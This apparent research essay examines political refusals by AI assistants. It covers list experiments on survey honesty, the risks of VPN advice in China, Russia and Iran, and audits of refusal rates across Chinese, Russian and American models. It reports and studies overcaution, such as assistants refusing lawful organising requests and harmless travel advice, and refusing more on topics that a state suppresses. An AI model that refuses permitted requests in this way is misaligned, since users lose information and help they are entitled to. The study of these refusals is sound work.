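Rare refusals could seriously damage some users' trust without noticeably changing a survey average. Suppose that 5 of every 100 users ask an assistant a sensitive question, are refused, and each lower their trust in it by a full point on the five-point scale that Huang and colleagues used. Average trust would drop by 0.05, which is less than the already tiny gap of 0.08 between DeepSeek and ChatGPT on competence. The average would barely change even if the people who care most about politics had largely stopped using the assistant for political questions.

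Demand for withheld information can also change. In Chen and Yang's experiment, four months of modest encouragement had effects that lasted a year after it ended. Using an assistant takes less effort than reading a foreign newspaper, since users can type a follow-up question without knowing which site to visit. If one frank answer about a censored event made people curious about others, they would soon run into refusals. But if an assistant leaves such events out, its answers give users no reason to become curious. The experiment ended years before chatbots became popular, so both possibilities are conjecture.

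Knowledge also did not spread far by itself. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In a simulation, giving every student access without encouragement raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. When every student also received encouragement, the share reached 98 percent.

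### Whether people say what they think

Except for those shown in behaviour, the attitudes reported above come from people answering questions in a country that punishes some answers. These people may say they accept censorship because they are afraid to say otherwise, in which case much of the apparent acceptance is insincere.

Self-censorship is common on Chinese social media. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 523 Weibo users for *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, and 90 percent said they had censored themselves. Their reasons included avoiding account suspension (61 percent), post deletion (53 percent) and a police summons (48 percent). Most said self-censorship made them less willing to express themselves (84 percent) and worsened their mood (80 percent).

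These answers show discontent, but the sample was far from typical. Four-fifths of the respondents were women and 70 percent were aged 18 to 24. Many came to the survey through a researcher's Weibo account, where people were already complaining about censorship. A Chinese survey platform shut the survey down after two days for containing politically sensitive questions, and Weibo suspended two of the researchers' accounts. The team moved the survey to Qualtrics, an American service, which may have made it easier for respondents to answer frankly.

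People can resent a change to a service and still keep using it. Soon after Weibo began displaying users' locations, 82 percent of respondents disliked the change, but 57 percent said they would keep using Weibo, and most of the others did not know whether they would. An AI assistant's popularity may likewise be a poor guide to whether its users approve of its refusals.

Respondents who thought self-censorship was necessary also tended to support censorship, which fits the idea of habituation. But so did those who said self-censorship hurt their mood and made them less willing to speak. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who see self-censorship as necessary try to solve the problem themselves instead of questioning the system. Their data are correlational, though, and don't show whether respondents support censorship out of resignation or approval.

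The usual way to detect insincere answers is a list experiment. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so the researchers cannot tell what any individual thinks of the sensitive one. The share who agree with it is

*share* = (average count with five statements) − (average count with four)

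If the averages are 2.3 and 2.0, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers then compare this with the share who agree when asked directly. A large difference suggests that people are hiding their views.

Chen and Yang included such a test, using the sensitive statement "I completely trust the central government of China". When asked directly, 68.9 percent of students told researchers they disagreed, compared with 69.7 percent when the list protected their answers. The difference was well within chance, so these students appear to have answered honestly. Fewer than 2 percent dropped out on reaching the sensitive questions.

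Samples of the wider public give different results. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 percent. Direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 percentage points. Even the lower figures may be too high, since people who think the government is watching the whole survey still have reason to hide their views in a list experiment. Nicholson and Huang also found that people overstated their support for abolishing presidential term limits and their trust in the central government, though a majority still trusted the central government after the correction.

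People can give insincere survey answers for reasons other than fear. China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that some Chinese citizens, having sat exams on Party ideology at school, treat surveys as tests with right and wrong answers. They might give the approved answer without feeling that they are hiding anything.

How much people conceal varies between countries. In a list experiment that Timothy Frye and colleagues ran in Russia in 2015, support for Vladimir Putin was about 80 percent, compared with 87 percent when people were asked directly. The gap may be wider now, because Russia has since passed wartime laws that punish criticism of the army.

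These results weaken the argument from trust but don't refute it. If somewhere between half and 70 percent of Chinese people sincerely support the Party, an assistant that follows the Party's limits still has a large audience who may find those limits legitimate. But 90 percent approval in an ordinary survey does not mean that 90 percent of people would tolerate refusals.

Insincerity could also have distorted the survey by Huang and colleagues, which asked directly about the Party and included no list experiment. If cautious respondents gave the Party high marks and, to be safe, rated the Chinese assistant a little higher too, while frank respondents did neither, DeepSeek's lead would grow with stated trust in the government, as it does in the table, even if nobody's real opinion of the assistant depended on politics. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Rating DeepSeek is much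 less dangerous than rating the Party, and very nervous people would probably not have joined a survey that required them to admit to using foreign AI. Average institutional trust was 3.67 out of 5, so not all respondents were giving the official answer.

Tony Yang assigned people to groups at random, which gives his experiments some protection against exaggerated support. If everyone exaggerated equally, the exaggeration would cancel out when he compared the groups. It would not cancel out if the examples themselves made people more careful. Respondents who had just learned that the authorities delete even trivial posts might have decided to avoid criticism in the survey, which would also look like greater support.

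Behaviour is harder to fake than survey answers, and Chen and Yang could see which sites students visited and whether they paid for access. The students showed indifference to foreign news in both their behaviour and their survey answers. This makes low demand the best supported of the three reasons, although it is also the least informative about how people react to a refusal. A comparable study of assistants would use conversation logs, with users' consent, to see whether people who meet a political refusal ask fewer questions afterwards or stop using the assistant.

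## The view that refusing protects users, tested on requests for circumvention tools

A refusal may make people safer even if they resent it or hardly notice it. This argument is most plausible when users ask how to reach blocked sites. A user who follows an assistant's advice about VPNs may break the law on a network that the authorities monitor, using software from a developer they don't know.

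Suppose a woman in western China asks an assistant for a VPN so that she can call her sister in Canada. Her request doesn't show whether she is a manager whose employer has an approved connection or a Uyghur whose phone the police might search. Batke and Edelson note that, for many Uyghurs, having a circumvention app can be cause for detention. Her request also doesn't show who shares her computer or whether her university records what she types. The assistant's information about the tools may be months old, and the censors may have since blocked the VPN that worked best last winter. If the recommendation is bad, she suffers for it, and the developer probably never finds out.

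A developer could reasonably decide to refuse everyone who asks for a circumvention tool. Most of those refused would have used one without harm, but they would lose only some time and convenience, whereas a few others could lose their freedom if the assistant helped them.

It is unclear how often assistants refuse requests for circumvention tools, or whether the rate varies by language or country. Refusal rates for other political questions are no guide, because a request for a VPN could trigger rules on illegal activity or computer security that a question about Tiananmen would not.

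### What the law forbids and whom the authorities punish

In China, using unapproved circumvention tools can lead to a fine, but the police have mostly pursued the people who run or sell them. In December 2018, police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan for using one called Lantern. They could not justify the penalty under the new cybersecurity law, so they cited 1996 rules on connecting to international networks, according to Global Voices' *Chinese authorities go after citizens for using VPNs, skirting online censorship* (2019).

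More recent cases are similar. In *No Scaling the Wall in Hubei*, Parete describes two penalty notices that police published in March 2026. One man was fined 200 yuan for using a proxy to reach TikTok and X, and the other was fined 500 yuan after ten officers raided his home. Parete suggests that the authorities are shifting from operators to ordinary users. Two notices are weak evidence of a shift, especially since the Guangdong police had fined a user more than seven years earlier. Batke and Edelson write that the vast majority of people who evade censorship never suffer serious harm, and that prison or a million-yuan penalty for using a VPN is extremely rare. But punishment is arbitrary, and those who receive it have no effective legal recourse.

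People who use circumvention tools face danger from institutions such as universities as well as from the police. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) reports that procurement documents suggest the authorities are moving from blocking the tools towards identifying and punishing the people who use them. A separate China Digital Times timeline collects cases from universities, hospitals and government offices since September 2026. A college in Yiwu awarded a contract for a system that would look up each account's foreign browsing, build profiles of individuals and recognise at least 200 underground VPN services. A faculty in Beijing warned students that a record of circumvention could cost them scholarships, postgraduate places and civil service jobs. One student reportedly had to explain himself after visiting the websites of an English exam and two immigration departments, without using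 a VPN. The timeline relies on one X account's posts, so some details may be wrong, although several entries describe notices on the institutions' own websites.

Helping other people get around censorship may soon become riskier. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law that would prohibit tools and services for obtaining blocked foreign information. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) lists penalties of fines of up to 5 million yuan and 15 days in detention for serious violations, and a ban on leaving the country for up to three years afterwards. The prohibition would also cover people who write tutorials, according to Jamestown Foundation's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* reports that the law was still awaiting enactment in February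 2026, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) does not list it among the laws adopted on 6 November.

The draft law would also apply to foreign organisations that provide internet services to people in China. The authorities could freeze their investments and bar them from entering the country. If the law passes, an assistant that explains how to set up a proxy might count as a prohibited service, and a foreign company could then refuse such requests in order to protect itself. Terms of service that require users to obey local law also mainly protect the company. A refusal on these grounds might keep a user safe, but it is not evidence that anyone considered the user's safety.

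Russia has concentrated on the companies that carry or disguise traffic. A law in force since November 2017 stopped short of banning VPNs but required VPN providers to keep their Russian users from reaching banned sites, and internet companies to block VPNs that failed to comply, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). A 2018 order prohibited internet companies from using the page that announces a block to explain how to get around it. Later rules cover searching and the advertising of VPNs, so a user who knew only the 2017 law could misjudge the risk.

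Russia may add more restrictions. The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026) describes a proposal to bar Russian hosting companies from renting servers for a year to the owners of VPNs and proxies on an official register. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in October 2026 the digital ministry was also considering sending all foreign traffic through state filtering equipment.

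Using a VPN can count against someone even where it is legal. Russian investigators have begun to cite a VPN or self-deleting messages as a reason to keep a suspect in custody before trial, according to CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026). An assistant that told a Russian activist only that the law permits VPNs would leave out this important risk.

The evidence from Iran concerns what users fear and which software has deceived them, not whom the courts punish.

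### Fake tools and stale advice

A proxy is a server that passes on a user's traffic, so the censor sees the proxy's address instead of the blocked site's. A VPN does the same through an encrypted connection. Tor sends the traffic through a network of servers run by volunteers. With a VPN or a simple proxy, the operator takes the place of the user's internet provider and can see which sites the user visits, so the choice of operator matters a great deal.

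In China, a VPN's operator may be approved by the state. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, examined leaked reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in the first half of 2023. Geedge could tell when people there were using WhatsApp, Google or Twitter. Batke and Edelson infer that most of the connections that succeeded ran through approved VPNs, since an unapproved one would have hidden the destination. Businesses that use approved VPNs know that they provide access without privacy, but a private user who followed advice simply to "use a VPN" might not.

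Criminals also exploit the demand for circumvention tools. For *Learning from Censored Experiences*, Pourabbas Vafa, Singhal and colleagues collected more than 50 million posts from Twitter and Telegram between September 2022 and January 2023, when Iran was restricting the internet during nationwide protests. Several popular Telegram channels that offered free VPNs were sharing malicious files. Technically skilled users warned others about fake apps and about an Instagram page that cheated its customers. When one tool, OpenVPN, suddenly began working again, some of these users suspected that the authorities had unblocked it to watch the people using it.

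Honest recommendations go out of date quickly. Within a week of Russia's parliamentary elections in September 2026, ten VPN services reported tighter blocking, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). The outlet that spoke to them withheld the services' names for security reasons, so an assistant could not have learned from that report which ones to stop recommending.

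In 2009 China's censors read Tor's public list of servers and blocked them all, Batke and Edelson explain. Tor hid its addresses better after that, but by 2016 the censors were finding them in the source code of each new release and blocking them before anyone in China could connect. The censors also look for unknown proxies, using equipment that detects random-looking traffic, then connects to the suspected server as a user would and checks how it responds. Lantern had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the beginning of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later.

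In Iran, the changes took only weeks. Twitter users suggested Tor at first, but discussion of it dropped to nothing after eight weeks. Mentions of Proton VPN rose by 30 percent after it began offering a free way to disguise its traffic. An assistant with information three months old could have recommended Tor after Iranians had stopped suggesting it, and missed Proton VPN's new feature.

All of this is a reason to be cautious about naming a particular product. It is a weaker reason to refuse all help, because an assistant does not need fresh data to warn people about fake apps or to explain that an approved VPN may be monitored.

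### How users choose a tool and come to trust it

The best evidence on how people choose circumvention tools comes from interviews that were not about AI assistants. For *Bridging Barriers*, Xue, Ablove and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people from 12 organisations that provide these tools, and 24 users, 16 from Russia and 8 from China. Nineteen of the users described finding tools through word of mouth, and eleven had used one tool to find or set up another. One of the eleven would download a shady-seeming free VPN from the Chinese app store and use it to look for something more reliable.

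Most of these users did not trust the tools they were using. Fifteen described a general mistrust between users and providers, and five feared the government might run some of the tools as traps or force the operators to cooperate. A provider said some competitors asked customers for identity documents so that they would have something to offer if the authorities came for them.

Users relied on circumvention tools anyway, mainly because they needed access. One remarked that "since I had to use it, I had to trust it". Another did not trust his tool, so he used it only to read, never to post anything sensitive. Others overestimated their tools, believing that a VPN would make them anonymous, although providers said they put access ahead of privacy.

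Providers believed that users trusted a tool mainly because it worked reliably. Reliability is a sensible test for services that often fail, but it would not reveal a VPN run by the police, since a competent police force would make sure it worked well.

Users' knowledge of the law was incomplete too. The Chinese participants had never heard of anyone getting into trouble just for using a circumvention tool, although police in Guangdong had fined someone for it years earlier. They thought that discussing the tools was riskier than using them, and that political use was riskier than entertainment. The Russian participants saw no legal problem in using a VPN, though some worried that VPNs could be banned completely at any time. If these beliefs are common, an assistant that explained the actual penalties would tell many users something new.

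Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues closely read several thousand Iranian posts. Among those by ordinary users about VPNs, 672 asked which ones worked or how well, and 63 raised security concerns. These are counts of posts rather than people, and the most frightened users may have asked in private or not at all. Still, someone who asks an assistant for a VPN that works in Tehran may well not ask whether it is safe, so the assistant would have to bring up safety itself.

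Both groups were probably more skilled than average. Xue and colleagues recruited many of their users through university mailing lists, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues warn that their data miss people with little experience of circumvention. Most of the people who could use an assistant's help may be inexperienced. Batke and Edelson estimate from the Xinjiang data that at least 0.4 percent of the region's people used a VPN each day and that the true figure was in the low single digits. They think use is higher elsewhere in China, where people have less to fear, but probably still below ten percent.

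### When a foreign assistant answers badly

Labour rights in China offer a useful comparison, because organising outside the official union is illegal but many workers have disputes with their employers. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a test of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on five situations: basic rights in an electronics factory in Guangdong, overtime in Hangzhou's technology companies, organising at work, the arrest of workers who tried to form a union at the company Jasic in 2018, and a protest by delivery drivers.

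The two foreign assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, answered. ChatGPT offered petitions, emails and lists of evidence for arbitration. But it also advised workers to contact Yirenping, an organisation that had closed years before, and China Labor Watch, which operates from overseas. Gazzetta warns that a worker who tried to contact them could attract surveillance. ChatGPT also suggested that isolated workers connect with more established support networks, which the government tries to prevent. Gemini had more current information and explained the Jasic case clearly, but it kept telling workers to consult a lawyer, and most have little access to one.

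DeepSeek refused direct questions about strikes and independent unions, sometimes after displaying part of an answer and deleting it. When the testers used milder language, it gave detailed advice suited to Chinese workplaces, including local office addresses and telephone numbers they had not requested. The advice varied between attempts, and DeepSeek refused to discuss some subjects however the testers phrased the question. Gazzetta points out that these attempts probably leave a record of what people want to know and how they try to find it out.

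ChatGPT's outdated advice could have put a user in danger without the user realising, which is the kind of harm that cautious developers worry about. However, Gazzetta reports no case of a worker who was harmed by following it. Its account gives no date, model versions or number of attempts, and current models may do better or worse. The testers also had far more time than a worker in the middle of a dispute, so their success with DeepSeek is weak evidence of what most workers would get.

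The example doesn't show that ChatGPT should have refused, either. Its general advice on gathering evidence didn't depend on the two organisations it named, and it could have warned that contacting any labour group might attract attention. It would have done better to leave out the names, or to check that the groups still existed and were safe to contact.

### Whether a refusal is safer than an answer

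The user has already sent the question by the time an assistant refuses it. If the police can read a domestic assistant's records, they can read a request for a VPN whether or not the assistant answered it. The Chinese draft law would increase this danger by requiring internet companies to monitor their users and help the police decrypt data. After a refusal without explanation, the user may reword the question several times and leave a longer record than one answer would have produced. But an answer may leave instructions on a phone that the police later search, which is a reason to keep answers short.

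A refusal by a foreign assistant often comes too late to protect the user. Many people in mainland China and Iran who ask ChatGPT about VPNs have already used a VPN or a mirror site to reach it. They may want a safer tool or a replacement for one that is failing, and a refusal leaves them with the tool they have.

People who get no help from an assistant may also turn to worse advisers, such as the Telegram channels that spread malicious files in Iran. How often they do so is a separate question, but it largely decides whether refusing protects anyone. If *g* is the share of users who install a tool after a reply and *r* is the chance that it gets them into serious trouble, a refusal is safer only if

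*g*<sub>refusal</sub> × *r*<sub>refusal</sub> < *g*<sub>answer</sub> × *r*<sub>answer</sub>

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. For the student in Shanghai, the main danger is fake software, so good advice halves the risk. For the Uyghur user, the main danger is the police finding a circumvention tool of any kind, so better software hardly helps.

| User | Reply | Install a tool, out of 100 | Chance of serious trouble | People in trouble |
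|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Shanghai | Refusal | 70 | 4% | 2.8 |
| Student in Shanghai | Answer that names a good tool | 90 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Uyghur in Xinjiang | Refusal | 30 | 20% | 6.0 |
| Uyghur in Xinjiang | Answer that names a good tool | 60 | 19% | 11.4 |
| Uyghur in Xinjiang | The same answer after a clear warning | 25 | 19% | 4.8 |

On these numbers, the refusal harms students and protects Uyghurs. An assistant that cannot tell them apart must consider how many of each are asking. If all harms counted equally, answering without a warning would be safer overall unless more than about 16 percent of the users were in the Uyghur user's position. But detention is much worse than a virus, and if it counts ten times as heavily, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. This is the most persuasive form of the argument for caution, because the danger to a small minority can be severe enough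 to outweigh the lesser risks to everyone else.

The last row shows that if a clear warning persuades enough people in Xinjiang not to install anything, the assistant can give everyone the same answer and still do better than a refusal for both groups. With these figures, fewer than 32 out of 100 must go ahead despite the warning. It is hard to say whether a warning would achieve that. The users Xue and colleagues interviewed often knew about the dangers and accepted them, but they were mostly students and professionals who had little reason to expect detention. A Uyghur user might already know the risk better than the assistant does, in which case neither a warning nor a refusal would change much.

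The calculation also counts only the harm that tools cause and leaves out the harm that a refusal does to someone who needs to read the news, apply to a foreign university or talk to relatives abroad.

A useful warning would need to be more specific than Gemini's advice to see a lawyer. For a user in China, the assistant could explain that police have fined ordinary people for using circumvention tools, that universities may record foreign browsing, and that people in Xinjiang risk detention for having such a tool. It could date its information and say that blocking may have changed since then. It could also warn the user to avoid files from strangers and that a state-approved VPN does not hide browsing from the authorities.

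The assistant should then direct the user to a regularly updated source, such as the provider's own notices. This can be difficult because censors often block the provider's website as well. Technically skilled Iranians told others to install only original software from reliable places like Google Play. The same advice would fail in China, where app stores may carry only approved VPNs. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country should ask, or at least avoid presenting advice for one country as if it applied everywhere.

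The safest answer for the woman who wants to call her sister might not name any tool. The assistant could tell her that having one may be dangerous where she lives, say that it is leaving out the instructions for that reason, and let her decide whether to ask again. This would be a partial answer, but she would know more about her risk than after a bare refusal.

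## Do assistants' refusals follow state restrictions?

A user can only guess at the cause of a single refusal, but researchers can learn more by sending thousands of requests and changing one thing at a time: the model, the country in the question, the language or the place they ask from. If refusals follow state restrictions, they should be common on subjects a government suppresses and rarer when the same request concerns another country.

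Chinese assistants' refusals closely follow state restrictions, so users who suspect these assistants of political limits are usually right. The refusals of some, but not all, foreign assistants also follow state restrictions. The few tests run from inside censored countries are too weak to show what responses people there receive.

### Chinese assistants on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site in 2015. The questions cover banned history, protests, dissidents, Taiwan and ethnic minorities. Pan and Xu asked most of the models every question in 100 separate conversations.

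When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused 0 to 3 percent of the time. Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", so some of the replies they counted may mean only that the model did not know the answer. But the method agreed with human judgement more than 90 percent of the time, and a few such errors could not explain so large a gap.

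The difference between Chinese and American models is less clear-cut for wrong answers. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models, but two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, were wrong only about 8 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

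Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than deliberate censorship. If the refusals came only from censored Chinese text in the training data, they should largely disappear when the questions are in English. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply less capable or more timid, they should also refuse questions on less sensitive topics. But the gap with American models shrank considerably on 30 such topics, which a censored Chinese search engine also covers.

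ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the government's rules took effect in August 2023. This suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins may also have made it more open.

Some of the refused requests were not about politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest this may be because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist would have little reason to suspect censorship, but if they are right, a political restriction caused DeepSeek to refuse a harmless request.

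Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the assistants Chinese people use now. Pan and Xu also accessed the models through developers' interfaces instead of the public apps, where they saw further controls, such as the deletion of whole conversations.

### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote requests on 18 subjects from an ordinary citizen who wants help with something lawful and nonviolent, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. One request about the minimum wage mentions Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in a third. The student in Guangzhou could make the same comparison by asking about Paris.

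They also varied whether the request was for or against the government and its collective-action potential, meaning how much it could help people organise, as distinct from expressing an opinion. A request with high potential might ask for help with a petition drive or a strike, while one with low potential might ask for help with a text that the user would research and write alone. Together these variations made 216 political requests. The table shows the percentage that each group of models openly refused in English.

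| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place | High collective-action potential | Low collective-action potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small downloadable: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

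The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the request concerned China. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, for example, it offered a practical plan, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Suppose the models would have refused 24 requests in 100 wherever the activity took place. They would then refuse 86 in 100 requests about China, 62 of them because of the setting. A user who blamed politics for one of these refusals would be right about 72 percent of the time.

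The Chinese models' refusals depended more on a request's potential for collective action than on whether the user supported the government. High collective-action potential raised their refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposition to the government raised it by 15. The models refused 54 percent of requests to organise peaceful, lawful activity in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests to criticise it individually and 24 percent of requests to support it individually.

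This pattern fits earlier research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors on Chinese social media often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action. A general reluctance to help with organising explains only a small part of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues tested apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive for a library, high collective-action potential raised refusals by 8 points.

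However, the models were less selective than the censors in that research. Their 42 percent refusal rate for criticism with low collective-action potential is an average over all three settings, and the rate for criticism of the Chinese government was almost certainly higher. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the four models could tell criticism from organising, correctly classifying such criticism as non-mobilising about 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, often refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

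The refusals may be broad because a company can get into serious trouble for an answer that goes too far, but usually loses little by refusing a harmless request. Liu and colleagues could not show that this was the cause.

When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, collective-action potential had about the same effect, but the gap in refusals between China and other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models also deflected in 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap, though not to its size in English. Someone who uses these assistants in Chinese would therefore get fewer open refusals than the table suggests and more answers that avoid the request.

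A broader comparison was much less informative. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 comparably harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this could easily have been due to chance, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. Because any cautious assistant might refuse to help with a coup, a model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to whether it follows state restrictions.

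### Russian assistants

The best comparison of Russian assistants with others is *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, which covers 14 models from about 2024. Researchers asked them to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. YandexGPT and GigaChat had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when the person was born in Russia, as a user who suspects domestic political limits would expect.

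DeepSeek and Qwen likewise refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but tended to leave out facts that most other models mentioned. That finding is based on only nine people born in China, because the researchers counted a fact as missing only if at least 80 percent of the models had included it.

An assistant that refuses most often about domestic figures is not necessarily following state restrictions. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google may have been most cautious about the politicians its users were most likely to ask about. There is stronger evidence of political limits on the Russian models, because officials were publicly attacking evasive assistants and Alexander Kraynov of Yandex had said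 his company avoided answers because it feared a ban.

None of these audits includes an Iranian assistant.

### Foreign assistants and repressive governments

The most direct test of foreign assistants is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the Board tested eight American and two Chinese models on five countries that actively punish criticism of those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

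For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, an office such as the presidency, an institution and the government in general. It asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, asked three yes-or-no questions about the target's merits, and made two requests involving violence. It sent every request five times and collected 13,524 usable replies.

The models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism, so the figures include some deflections as well as open refusals. These figures are averages, and the rates varied widely between models, as the Board's figures for eight of the ten show.

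| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two DeepSeek models, which are Chinese, do not account for the overall pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps about as large as theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger one. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups almost equally, so its refusals look like general caution. Google's two models behaved quite differently, which shows that a user can't infer much from a company's name or nationality.

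When asked for opinions, however, the models declined to answer 41 percent of the yes-or-no questions for both permissive and restrictive countries. They also refused 94 percent of requests involving violence for permissive countries and 92 percent for restrictive ones. State restrictions therefore seem to affect some kinds of help much more than others. The models were more willing to write limericks than protest flyers, which again suggests that the potential for organising affects whether they refuse.

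When the models did give opinions, those opinions varied with the country. The models were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, which is not a sign of deference to restrictive governments. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. In 57 percent of those cases the reasoning mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. These answers may have been based more on the protester's safety than on the government's merits, although the question was whether there were good reasons to protest.

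DeepSeek's opinions came closer to political loyalty. Both of its models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese. Across the three opinion questions, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to China in 84 percent of its answers but to Turkey in only 2 percent, so general politeness towards governments doesn't explain its favourable answers about China.

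The refusals did not follow national law exactly. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against President Erdoğan. Taiwan has strong free speech protections, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 percent of those about the other permissive places. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject because of Beijing's claim to it, but the Board did not test that explanation.

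The Board sent every request in English, from an Australian internet address, to models running mainly in the United States, and switched off the cloud companies' extra safety filters. Some American models were less willing to help an English speaker in a free country criticise repressive governments, but the Board did not test what a Thai speaker in Bangkok or a Chinese speaker in Guangzhou would receive. A company might apply stricter limits in those places, or none at all, and a model might behave differently in another language.

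The American models that Liu and colleagues tested, which included newer releases, refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries. The Chinese models refused far more of the requests set in China, 86 percent, but a user who tried both versions of a request might reasonably suspect the American models too.

### The user's location and language

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, tried to measure the effect of location on models' replies. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages, using VPNs to send requests to the online models from 12 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. They used "moderation" to mean refusals, evasions, heavy disclaimers, missing details and falsehoods. They also counted disagreement with a hateful statement as moderation, so a moderated reply did not necessarily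 withhold anything.

Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 percent against an average of 29.8 percent, but this could be because of which models answered requests from there, even if none treated Russians differently. Only three of the eight online models did so (DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2), and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate of all the models. Models that moderate less, such as those from OpenAI, were missing from Russia's average. For political material alone, Russia's rate was 15 percent below average.

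Only DeepSeek answered requests from Iran, and only DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini answered requests from China. The other companies' systems replied that they did not serve the country. For users in Iran, refusal of service is therefore much better documented than any political limit on what foreign assistants will say.

Comparing the same model across countries avoids this problem. Lipphardt and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash's moderation rate on statements about German politics was over 50 percent when queried from India, about 35 percent from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. Location may therefore affect moderation, but these rates bear no obvious relation to censorship in the three countries. The researchers did not repeat each query several times, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

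Refusal rates by language did not follow state restrictions either. Zulu had the highest overall rate, 34 percent, although the researchers used it to represent South Africa, which Freedom House rates as free. They suspect that the models refused more often in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text. A Persian or Uzbek speaker could run into the same problem and mistake a model's weakness in their language for political censorship.

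The model's origin made a clearer difference. On statements chosen for their sensitivity in China, DeepSeek's online service had a moderation rate of 47 percent, while the other online models averaged 20 percent.

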